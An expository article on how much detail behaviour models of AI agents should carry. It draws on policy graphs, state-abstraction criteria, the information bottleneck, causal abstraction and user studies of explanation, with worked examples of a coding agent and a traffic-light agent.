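# How much detail an explanation of AI behaviour should carry

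## Behaviour models and their level of detail

A behaviour model is a simplified description of what an AI system does that a reader can use to explain or predict its actions. It can be a graph, a set of rules or a few sentences of prose. Researchers in explainable AI build such models because the systems are too large or too closed to read. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare a simplified model to a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, because a person who has one can answer "what if" questions without outside help.

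The need is clearest with AI agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The code of such an agent mostly passes text between the language model and its tools. The choices come from the model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, and outsiders often have access to neither the code nor the weights. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) therefore build their models only from watching what an agent does and what happens around it. They also point out that the most reliable explanation of a complex system would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest one to understand might be a simplified description that misleads.

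A trace is a log of an agent's actions and observations during one run. In principle anyone can read a trace, but traces are very long. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 traces of coding agents and found an average of 35,664 lines, compared with about 35 nodes in a graph of the same run. They also gave five people ten minutes at a time to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with a text viewer and 21 with the graphs. Everyone used the text viewer first and the tasks suited a visual search, so the gap probably overstates the graphs' advantage.

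Besides being long, a trace covers only a single run. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) note in *ATLAS* that a reader of one successful trace still does not know whether the agent's approach always works, or which observations influence its decisions. Finding out requires combining many runs into one description.

### States, actions and transitions

Most behaviour models of agents consist of states, actions and transitions. A state is one of the distinct situations in the model. An action is something the agent does in a state, and a transition leads from one state to the next with a certain probability.

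Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a policy graph, in which two probabilities matter. P(a | s) is the chance that the agent takes action a when it is in state s, so it describes the agent. P(s′ | a, s) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes that action there, so it describes the agent's surroundings. Their product is the number on the arrow between the two states:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s)

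Both are estimated from counts. If an agent was in state s forty times and took action a thirty of those times, the estimate of P(a | s) is 0.75.

Counting only works when situations recur, and real situations almost never recur exactly. The model's builder therefore needs an abstraction, a mapping that drops or merges details so that many real situations become one state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. Three predicates allow up to 8 states and ten allow up to 1,024, so a builder who keeps adding distinctions soon has a graph too large for anyone to understand. Granularity is how finely a model divides situations and actions, so a fine model has more states than a coarse one.

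### One run at three levels of detail

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that rejects the date 29 February, and the agent issues 13 commands.

| Step | Command | Tool | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder src | File lister | Searching |
| 2 | Search for "parse_date" | Text search | Searching |
| 3 | Open dates.py | File viewer | Searching |
| 4 | Open test_dates.py | File viewer | Searching |
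| 5 | Edit dates.py, line 40 | Editor | Editing |
| 6 | Run test_dates.py (fails) | Test runner | Testing |
| 7 | Open dates.py | File viewer | Searching |
| 8 | Edit dates.py, line 52 | Editor | Editing |
| 9 | Run test_dates.py (fails) | Test runner | Testing |
| 10 | Open dates.py | File viewer | Searching |
| 11 | Edit dates.py, line 57 | Editor | Editing |
| 12 | Run test_dates.py (passes) | Test runner | Testing |
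| 13 | Run a script that enters 29 February | Script runner | Testing |

Under the simplest rule, the model's state is the last thing the agent did, ignoring the moment before the first command. If each different command counts separately, the model has nine states, because the agent opened dates.py three times and ran test_dates.py three times, and repeated commands share a state. It has six states if only the tool counts and three if only the phase counts.

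The nine-state model shows which lines the agent changed, but a reader can't use it to predict what the agent would do after editing some other file, because no state covers that edit. The six-state model offers some basis for a prediction, because the agent ran the tests after each of the three times it used the editor. (Three cases are weak evidence; a real model would pool many runs.) But the six-state model no longer shows which file the agent kept reopening. The three-state model still shows that the agent went back from testing to searching twice, and a reader can compare this with the behaviour of another agent that has quite different tools. It doesn't show whether the last check used the project's own tests or a new script.

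None of the three models includes the test results. In the six-state model, after running the tests, the agent opens a file with probability 2/3 and runs a script with probability 1/3. Splitting that state into "tests failed" and "tests passed" adds only one state, but the agent's choice no longer looks random. It always opens a file after a failure and runs the script after a pass. The chance is now in the test results, since the agent always runs the tests after an edit and they fail two times out of three. So two models of nearly the same size can differ a good deal in what a reader can predict from them.

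Descriptions of real coding agents have similar layers. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) starts from normalized steps, turns each into a standard action such as a file read or a search, and derives broad phases. Choosing the categories takes judgement, and researchers choose differently. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 symbols, with separate ones for a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts individual tool calls into 10 types and four phases on one benchmark, and labels whole turns with five phases on another.

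### Ways to simplify

A short description can come about in several ways, and each has its own way of going wrong.

The builder can drop a detail, as with the line numbers and test results above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether such omissions can make a model false. Some hold that an abstraction only leaves out certain features, so what remains is still true. Others allow that it can be false, for instance when it leaves out a causal influence. The missing test results show why this is hard to settle. The figure of 2/3 is a correct count, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the agent chooses at random.

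Merging combines several actions into one state, so listing, searching and opening all become "searching". This makes a model more general, because merged states permit sequences that never occurred. In the nine-state model above, a run could go straight from the first look at dates.py to the edit on line 57, pass the tests and finish. That sequence never occurred, though each step in it did. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, depend on this effect when they learn models automatically, since without it a model would fit only the runs it was learned from. Merging also takes more than a lookup table from commands to phases. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, found that the same command can serve different purposes. For example, an agent may run tests before any edit to locate a bug, and afterwards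 to check the repair. Their rules therefore consider what the agent has already done before assigning a phase.

A model can also cover only part of the behaviour, such as successful runs or a single decision. Everything in it may be accurate, but readers may wrongly apply it to cases it doesn't cover. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier studies in which users formed beliefs about the whole system from explanations of single cases.

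Finally, the builder can replace the true mechanism with a simpler one. In the invented agent, a language model picks each command afresh from the text in its context, but a manual might describe the agent as following a checklist: search, edit, test, and start again if the tests fail. This description may be good enough until the agent does something that is not on the checklist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of deliberate distortion, in which physicists treat an ice rink as frictionless.

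### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

Fidelity is how closely a behaviour model matches what the system does. A single fidelity score can hide two different faults, so it helps to have separate terms for them. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of a music recommender, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed two from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

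An explanation can be sound but incomplete, or complete but unsound. "After each edit, the agent ran the tests" is sound as an account of the invented run, but very incomplete, because it leaves out how the agent found the right file. The checklist is fairly complete, because it has a place for all 13 steps, but it is unsound as an account of how the agent chooses. A reader who only wants to guess the next phase may never notice this fault, but a programmer who looks for the checklist in order to change it will notice quickly.

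Interpretability, by contrast, depends on the reader, because it is how well a given reader can understand and use a model. The best evidence for it is the reader's performance on a task. Reading effort is the time and thought the reader needs to understand and use the model. Kulesza and colleagues argue that users have limited time and interest, so more information does not automatically help.

### What readers want, and what they understand

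A developer builds, tests or repairs the system. An end user acts on its outputs or is affected by them. Jyu and colleagues list questions typical of developers: did the agent find the bug before it started editing, did it keep going over the same files, did it properly check its repair, and how do failed runs differ from successful ones? Answering them requires a behaviour model detailed enough to identify a place in the run. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) likewise holds that the right level of abstraction depends on the context, and that people who debug a model want more faithful information.

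End users usually have a decision to make. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes people such as lenders, who use a system's predictions, may have to answer for the result, and want to know whether they can reasonably trust the output. Knowing how to use a system is often enough for them, while a developer needs to know how and why it works. But an end user who wants to correct a music recommender is doing some minor debugging, and needs some of the same knowledge as a developer.

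Asking either reader whether they have understood is a poor way to find out. Felt understanding is what readers report about themselves, while measured understanding is what they can demonstrate. A common test of measured understanding is to have people predict what the system will do on a new input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses the term simulatability for how well people can do this from a model's explanations.

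How well people think they understand a model can diverge from how well they do on a test of it within an hour. Chromik and colleagues had 107 crowd workers study a program that predicted the risk of loan default. On a seven-point scale, the workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations and at 4.75 afterwards. On a test, they then got an average of 2.66 out of 8 predictions right, where guessing would have given 1.86. After they saw their results, their rating fell to 3.64. The explanations may have taught them something, but far less than they thought. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that 128 people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher with AI-written explanations, but because such ratings can be wrong, this result shows only that people felt they understood more.

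Testing whether people can predict an AI's decisions doesn't show whether they can explain them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI, and some predicted well while describing the wrong rule. Participants' ratings of themselves tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so readers given a flawed explanation can't rely on their feeling of having understood.

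People's satisfaction with an explanation may not reflect how much they learn from it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security payments. One group got reasons, such as that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later. Another got empty statements, such as that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. Both groups were equally satisfied with the AI helper. On a later test, the group given reasons was off by 2.52 years per choice and the group given empty statements by 3.05, slightly worse than the 2.87 for people given no explanations.

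A persuasive explanation can do harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations participants found most helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer were ones a model had produced independently of that answer. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. Accepting an AI system's wrong answer is called overreliance, and satisfaction surveys will not detect it.

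Anyone choosing a level of detail therefore faces three questions. How does the level of detail affect what developers and end users understand, as shown by what they can do afterwards? Can the effort of reading a model be weighed against its benefit, so that one could tell when another ten states are worth including? When a simplification must leave something out, which features of the behaviour should it keep?

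## Theories of which details can be left out

A theory of simplification has to specify what must be kept. Researchers in reinforcement learning, information theory, causal modelling and philosophy give different answers, and an example with only three situations shows how much the choice of answer matters.

### A rare decision and a misleading score

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, and the agent's moves don't affect which colour comes next. Going up is rewarded on green and penalised on red, and no other move is rewarded or penalised. The agent behaves optimally by always going left on yellow, choosing left, down or right with equal probability on red, and always going up on green.

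Suppose a behaviour model may have only two states, so two colours must share one. A common score for such a model is action entropy, which is how uncertain a reader who knows the current state remains about the agent's next action. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For one state s, the formula is

H(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s)

where the sum runs over the actions. The score of the whole model is the average over its states, weighted by how often each occurs, and lower is better.

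If red and yellow share a state, the agent is in it for 95 lights out of 100. It goes left at 65 of them (50 yellow and 15 red), down at 15 and right at 15, which gives 1.216 bits. Green adds nothing, because the agent always goes up at green lights. The average over all 100 lights is 0.95 × 1.216 = 1.155 bits.

If yellow and green share a state, the agent goes left at 50 of those 55 lights and up at 5, which gives 0.439 bits. Red, with its even choice among three moves, has 1.585 bits. The average is 0.55 × 0.439 + 0.45 × 1.585 = 0.955 bits. (Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues print 0.89 and 0.71 for the two models. Those figures don't follow from their formula and these percentages, but the order is the same.)

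So the model that hides the agent's one important decision gets the better score. Its reader sees an agent that nearly always goes left and occasionally goes up for no visible reason. Merging red and green, a case they don't discuss, is worse still. It gives the lowest entropy of any two-state model, but it combines the colour on which going up earns a reward with the colour on which it brings a penalty. The right-hand column below shows how a program would do if it copied the agent by drawing actions at random from the model's probabilities, with one point for each reward and minus one for each penalty.

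| Colours that share a state | Action entropy (bits) | Copy's points per 100 lights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 5 |
| Red and yellow | 1.155 | 5 |
| Yellow and green | 0.955 | 0.5 |
| Red and green | 0.948 | −4 |
| All three | 1.441 | −2 |

The score goes wrong because it treats all uncertainty alike. The agent often wavers on red, which is harmless, while a mistake on green would be rare but serious. An unweighted average over the states would put the right model ahead in this case (0.61 bits against 1.01 for merging yellow and green). But it would also count every rare state, even a trivial one, as much as a common one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues prefer to add hypotheses about the agent's goals and score the model on those as well.

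### Merging situations that are alike

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers merge situations to make problems small enough to solve. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the many existing methods by what they preserve. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of such a problem.) The same researchers restate the list in a later paper: Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give five criteria. Four of them matter most here, from the strictest to the loosest:

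- **Same dynamics and rewards.** Two situations may share a state only if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same states with the same probabilities.
- **Same action values.** The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Every action must have the same value in both situations.
- **Same best action, with the same value.** The values of the other actions may differ.
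- **Same best action.** Nothing else has to match.

A hypothetical agent illustrates what is lost at each step. It receives five kinds of bug report, and for each it can patch the program or ask the user for more information, with no penalty for waiting.

| Report | Points for patching | Points for asking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, at once | 2 |
| B | 10, after a delay | 2 |
| C | 10, at once | 6 |
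| D | 4, at once | 1 |
| E | 1, at once | 5 |

The strictest criterion keeps all five reports separate. If only action values count, A and B merge, because the delay doesn't change the totals. C joins them once the value of asking no longer matters, and D joins once only the best action counts. That leaves two states, "patch" and "ask". A reader can use them to predict what a perfect agent would do, but not to work out how bad a mistake would be. Asking when the agent should patch loses eight points on report A and three on report D.

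The loosest criterion, which preserves only the best action, can lead an agent to a bad plan. Situations with the same best action may lead to very different rewards, and merging them hides the difference. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a small grid world whose four variables are the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Preserving the action values requires X, Y and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. Planning with X alone produces a policy that is not the best one in the full world, whereas the stricter criteria all guarantee a best policy. A reader can therefore safely use a model of best actions to look up what to do now, but not to work out a new plan.

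Exact criteria also permit very little merging in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate matches in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* because exact criteria don't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. The strictest criterion is also hard to apply. Jong and Stone, who proposed merging by best action, note that checking for the same dynamics requires the true model of the environment, which someone explaining an unfamiliar agent from its traces rarely has.

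These criteria have a deeper problem when applied to explanation. They were made for choosing good actions, but an explanation has to describe what a particular agent does. In the traffic light example, "up" is one of the best actions on yellow as well as on green, so a designer could merge the two colours and have an agent go up on both without losing any reward. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that this grouping cannot represent an optimal policy, but strictly that holds only for a model that copies their agent's habit of going left on yellow. Although the grouping does no harm when building an agent, it would make an explanation of theirs misleading because it hides that habit.

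Which details can be left out depends on the task. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for which details are irrelevant when using one policy's records to estimate how well another would do.

### Paying for detail in bits

The criteria above are all-or-nothing, but a reader may accept a little less accuracy in return for a much shorter model. Rate-distortion theory, a part of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon, can express this trade-off. One first chooses a measure of error, called distortion, and the largest average error one will accept. The theory then gives the smallest number of bits a description needs to stay within that limit. In the traffic light example, the error could be the points that a copying program loses, in which case merging red and yellow causes no error. The theory does not supply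 the measure of error, and a different model might be best under a different measure.

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced a variant in 1999, the information bottleneck, in which a question takes the place of the error measure. One looks for the abstraction Z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(S;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

S is the full situation, Z is the state of the behaviour model, and Y is what the reader wants to know. I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. I(S;Z) is how much of the full situation the model retains, which serves as the model's size. I(Z;Y) is how much the model's state reveals about the answer. The number β sets how many extra bits of size the reader will accept for one more bit of information about the answer. When β is low, the best model is very coarse, and as β rises, the best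 model keeps more distinctions.

If Y is the agent's next action, then I(Z;Y) is the uncertainty about the action before the reader sees the state, minus the action entropy. Action entropy therefore measures only a model's benefit, not its size. Adding the size changes the result at the traffic light. Of the five ways to group the three colours, putting them all in one state is best when β is below 1, merging red and yellow is best between 1 and about 2.15, and keeping all three apart is best above that. Neither of the two misleading models is best at any β. They give more information about the next action than the model that singles out the rare green light, but each has a size of about one bit, compared with 0.29 bits for that model.

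Changing Y can reverse this ranking. The next table lists the size of each model and the number of bits it gives about four questions: which action comes next, whether the agent goes up, whether it goes left, and whether it goes down.

| Colours that share a state | Size | Next action | Up? | Left? | Down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Red and yellow | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
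| Yellow and green | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Red and green | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to know when the agent goes up needs only a model that separates green from the other colours. The model that merges red and green gives nearly all the information about when the agent goes left, and the model that merges yellow and green gives all the information about when it goes down. Each of these three two-state models is the best of the five for one of these questions, over some range of β.

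The formula is a limited guide to explanation. Bits depend on how often something happens, not on how much it matters. If green became a hundred times rarer, the formula would give "up?" almost no value, although a wrong move on green would do as much harm as before. The size term is also a poor measure of reading effort. A graph with two boxes takes about as long to read whether one box stands for 5% of the time or for half of it, but the formula gives sizes of 0.29 bits and 1 bit. Someone also has to choose β, which means finding out how much the reader's time is worth.

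Another problem is that, as long as the probabilities come from watching the agent, no choice of β or Y can separate the details the agent responds to from those that only occur alongside them. Suppose the traffic light has a small lamp on its post that comes on whenever the signal is green. A model with the states "lamp on" and "lamp off" is exactly as informative as one with "green" and "not green", even though the agent ignores the lamp when a technician switches it on by hand.

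### Models that stay right under intervention

Causal abstraction adds the requirement that a simple model give the right result when someone interferes with the system, as well as when it runs undisturbed. Models built only from observed behaviour cannot guarantee this. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that their policy graphs can't answer questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because answering them requires more than statistics.

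The general theory, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out for the study of neural networks, is meant to keep researchers from telling plausible stories that have nothing to do with a network's workings. A version of the definition appears in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Let L be the detailed system and H the simple model. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers,

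τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the real system and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and making the matching change in the simple model.

Their worked example is a task that takes two pairs of items as input, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check the second, and compare the results. The detailed system is a neural network with 13 units. Two units in its first layer process the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, with any negative result replaced by zero. Their values are equal exactly when the pair matches, so together the two units correspond to the simple model's first step.

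Researchers can test this by giving the network two matching pairs, for which the answer is "yes", and then overwriting the two units with 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first pair didn't match. Changing the first check to "no match" in the simple model changes its answer to "no", and the network's answer also becomes "no". Replacing internal values with those from another input is known as an interchange intervention. The simple model has no counterpart for the four units in the network's second layer, and leaving them out never makes it wrong in these tests.

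Agreement under interventions shows which details can safely be left out, but not how many to leave out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Agreement under interventions also does not determine where in the system each concept is located, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains. A stricter form, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each concept a separate block of the system's variables.

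### How much work may the translation do?

In a trained network, a concept such as "the first pair matches" is usually spread over many units that also have other roles. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to redescribe the units' values as a new set of variables, without losing information, and then look for the concept among those variables. Geiger and colleagues report that a simple rotation was enough for a network trained on the matching task, but the definition does not limit the map to rotations.

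Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions, none of them very demanding:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer can take on values that lead to any given output.
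- The network is large enough, and has its steps in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem extends even beyond the theorem. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With a flexible map, they found the algorithm in all of them. The fit was perfect even in untrained models with random weights.

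The likely reason is that a powerful map can compute the answer itself if the network's layers preserve the whole input. An explanation of three short steps may therefore be short only because it leaves out the computation done by an eight-layer map. An accurate measure of an abstraction's length would have to include the map.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide which maps to allow, although limiting them seems an obvious remedy. This is the dilemma in their paper's title. In the largest of their language models, linear maps became more successful during training as the model's own performance improved, which makes such maps look trustworthy. But there is evidence that networks also encode some concepts in non-linear ways, and linear maps would miss those.

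Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. They think it is harmless to say that a network "implements" an algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map does let a person control the network in the algorithm's terms, however strange the required changes are. But an implementation isn't yet a good explanation, because readers usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just how it handles one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

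Their example is a child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really checks each pair and then compares the results, the child should also be able to solve the task with arrows that point up or down. A contrived map that fits only the old examples gives no reason to expect the child to succeed with arrows.

In one of the 2025 experiments, the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. This supports the reply, because it shows that a test on new cases can expose at least some empty abstractions. But someone must still decide which new cases count, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that good explanations depend on the goals, limits and background knowledge of the people who use them. They expect the right limits on maps to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

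Keeping the maps simple does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a language model that adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 + 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 + 11 doesn't. If the model has an internal "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made such swaps work. But when the researchers deleted the part of the network's activity that the map had picked out, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently doesn't need that part to add.

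The map had joined two unrelated patterns, one that differs between sums with and without a carry and one that shifts the answer by ten. With the same method, the researchers even found a rule they had designed to be absurd, in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is plural. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small loss in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof. Still, a high score on interchange interventions can't by itself show that a simple model describes how the network works.

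### Causes that are neither too specific nor too general

Philosophers have met the same problem in everyday explanations. *Proportionality* (2021), an article on the website Philosophy of Brains, retells an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo prefers to say that she pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet. He even holds that the "scarlet" explanation is false in this case, since it wrongly suggests that another shade of red would have made a difference. "Because it was coloured" would be too general, as she would have ignored a blue target. A proportional cause has as much detail as the effect depends on and no more. James Woodward, another philosopher, expresses the idea by saying that differences in the cause should correspond to differences in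 the effect.

The traffic-light agent went up because the light was green. "Because it was bright green" has too much detail if the agent ignores brightness, and "because it wasn't red" has too little, since the agent goes left on yellow.

In a related account, Michael Strevens gives a procedure for deciding which details to leave out. He starts with a true, detailed causal story from which the event follows, then removes details or makes them vaguer as long as the event still follows. What remains when nothing more can be cut is what made the difference. If a cannonball breaks a window, its exact weight can be left out, but the fact that it was heavy and fast must stay. Taken too far, the procedure would lead to statements like "either a cannonball hit the window or someone slammed it", from which the event also follows. Strevens therefore requires the remaining story to describe a single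 kind of causal process. Deciding whether two processes are of one kind is not easy, so this step still requires some judgement.

Some critics object to proportionality as a condition on what counts as a cause. Suppose a pigeon pecks only at patches that are both red and round. The redness alone would not have made it peck, but we would still say the redness played a part. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that the condition is a flaw in theories that use it to defend mental causes against the claim that physical causes are already enough to produce the effects. This objection is serious for proportionality as a theory of causation, but much weaker against proportionality as advice about what to put in an explanation.

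A more important objection for the choice of detail is that a complete list of shades, with Sophie's response to each, also matches her pecking exactly. Woodward's later work allows for this, since proportionality there permits a coarse description but doesn't require one. Proportionality can therefore rule out "scarlet" on its own and "coloured", but not the long list. "Red" is preferable to the list because it is shorter, which matters only to someone who has to read the description.

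The right level of detail also depends on the effect being explained. If Sophie pecked faster at scarlet than at crimson, "red" would still explain why she pecked, but not why she pecked so fast.

### Does the system or the question set the level?

A system's own structure partly settles how finely to describe it. Once the question is fixed, the system determines the coarsest grouping of states that loses nothing needed to answer it. The traffic-light agent behaves differently on each colour, so a perfect model of its next action needs three states. If it ignores brightness, a fourth state for bright green adds nothing for any reader. The system also determines which abstractions are false. Whether a language model uses a particular "carry" variable to add is a fact about that model, whatever the reader's interests. Geiger and colleagues add that in some networks, general methods seem to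 replace memorised answers during training. This makes a reasonable case that a description in terms of the general method reflects the system's own structure.

But which grouping loses nothing depends on the question. A reader who asks only whether the agent goes up can merge red and yellow without loss, but a reader who asks whether it goes left cannot. In a realistic system, the lossless grouping will often have nearly as many states as the trace has steps, which makes it useless. Some information then has to be left out, and the structure of the system doesn't determine how much loss a given reader should accept. For the same question about the next action, a reader with a β of 1.5 should get two states and a reader with a β of 3 should get three.

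The best level of detail therefore depends on the question and the reader, but this doesn't make all simplifications equally good. The system limits which models are true and how much each one reveals, and the question and the reader determine which of the remaining models to use. For the coding agent that repaired the date bug, splitting the testing state into "failed" and "passed" lowers the action entropy there from 0.92 bits to zero. That is well worth one more state for a developer who wants to know what the agent does next, but it doesn't help a user who only wants to know which files the agent changed.

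## Measurements on models recovered from agents' recorded actions

Researchers can measure by computer how much a behaviour model loses when they make it coarser. They record many runs of an agent, build models at different levels of detail from the same traces, and compare how large the models are, how well they match further runs and how useful they are for prediction. These tests take little effort because nobody has to read the models, but they measure interpretability only indirectly.

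### Policy graphs and the commitment threshold

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues made such comparisons in 2024 with agents that play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. To earn points, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and carry it to a serving counter. A policy graph can show that a cook usually picks up an onion in a certain state, but not what the onion is for.

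The researchers therefore add guesses about the agent's goals, which they call desires. Each desire is defined by a set of states from which the agent could reach the goal in one action, together with that action. For delivering soup, these are the states in which the cook holds soup and faces the serving counter, and the action is "interact". A program then uses the graph to calculate I_d(s), the probability that an agent in state s will go on to fulfil desire d. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the paths from s that lead to fulfilling d.

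Few people would say that a cook with a 5% chance of delivering soup intends to do so. The commitment threshold C sets the lowest probability at which an explanation may name an intention. Two figures describe the result:

share of time explained = Σ P(s)

reliability = Σ P(s) I_d(s) / Σ P(s)

All the sums are over states where I_d(s) is at least C, and P(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the share of time explained "interpretability", but it is measured without readers. This measure is closer to completeness, and reliability is closer to soundness.

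Suppose a cook spends 10% of its time in states from which it delivers soup with a probability of 0.95, 20% in states where the probability is 0.7, 30% where it is 0.4, and the rest where it is close to zero. With the threshold C at 0.9, the model assigns the intention to deliver soup 10% of the time, and the cook delivers it in 95% of those cases. With C at 0.5 the figures are 30% and 78%, and with C at 0.3 they are 60% and 59%. Lowering C can never make the model more reliable, because every state it adds has a lower probability than the states already included. Changing C only trades one figure against the other, so to improve both, the builder has to change the predicates or the list of desires.

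With C at 0.5, results in Overcooked varied a lot. For one agent in a divided kitchen, where the cooks pass ingredients over a counter, the model could name an intention 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled 91% of these intentions. In a small shared kitchen, the agents that specialised in delivering soup nearly always fulfilled their intentions, but the model could name one only about 15% of the time. An agent that moved at random also looked reliable, because in a few states random moves eventually end in a delivery, but in the small kitchen it was in such states less than 0.1% of the time. A reliability figure is therefore of little use without the share of time in which the model can name an intention.

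By looking only at the gaps in the explanation, a developer can learn where the model needs another desire or predicate and where the agent needs more training. In one recorded run, the model could not assign the cook any intention for about 80 steps, while both pots were full of soup and the cook waited for a plate that its partner didn't pass. Later the same cook got stuck holding soup in front of an onion on the counter, a state that had never occurred in the runs used to build the graph.

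### Four sets of predicates, and measures that disagree

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built four versions of each graph, each with a different set of predicates. The basic set describes what the cook is holding, the state of the pots and the next move towards each kind of item. The others add what the partner is holding, where the partner is, or both. For each version, they calculated the action entropy and had a program imitate the agent by following the graph. The table shows the results for an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player. With the original agent, the pair scored 251 points in the small kitchen and 108 in the divided one.

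| Predicates | Action entropy, small kitchen | Copy's change in score | Action entropy, divided kitchen | Copy's change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 1.46 | −61 | 1.70 | −108 |
| Plus what the partner holds | 1.41 | −35 | 1.57 | −108 |
| Plus where the partner is | 1.38 | −25 | 1.65 | +1 |
| Plus both | 1.31 | −7 | 1.49 | +9 |

In the small kitchen, more detail helps steadily. In the divided kitchen, the copy's score depends almost entirely on whether the graph includes the partner's position. Without it the copy scores nothing, and with it the copy does as well as the original. Action entropy does not reflect this, since it falls further when the builder adds what the partner holds (to 1.57 bits) than where the partner is (to 1.65 bits). This is the same weakness as in the traffic-light example, now in a trained agent.

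Other measures rank the sets differently. A finer graph has more possible next states, so knowing the current state leaves more uncertainty about the next one. In the small kitchen, this uncertainty grows from 0.52 bits with the basic set to 0.90 bits with the richest, which more than cancels the gain in predicting actions. The intention figures are slightly better for the simpler sets in the small kitchen and hardly differ between the four sets in the divided one. A builder would therefore choose the richest set based on the copy's score but the basic set based on total entropy.

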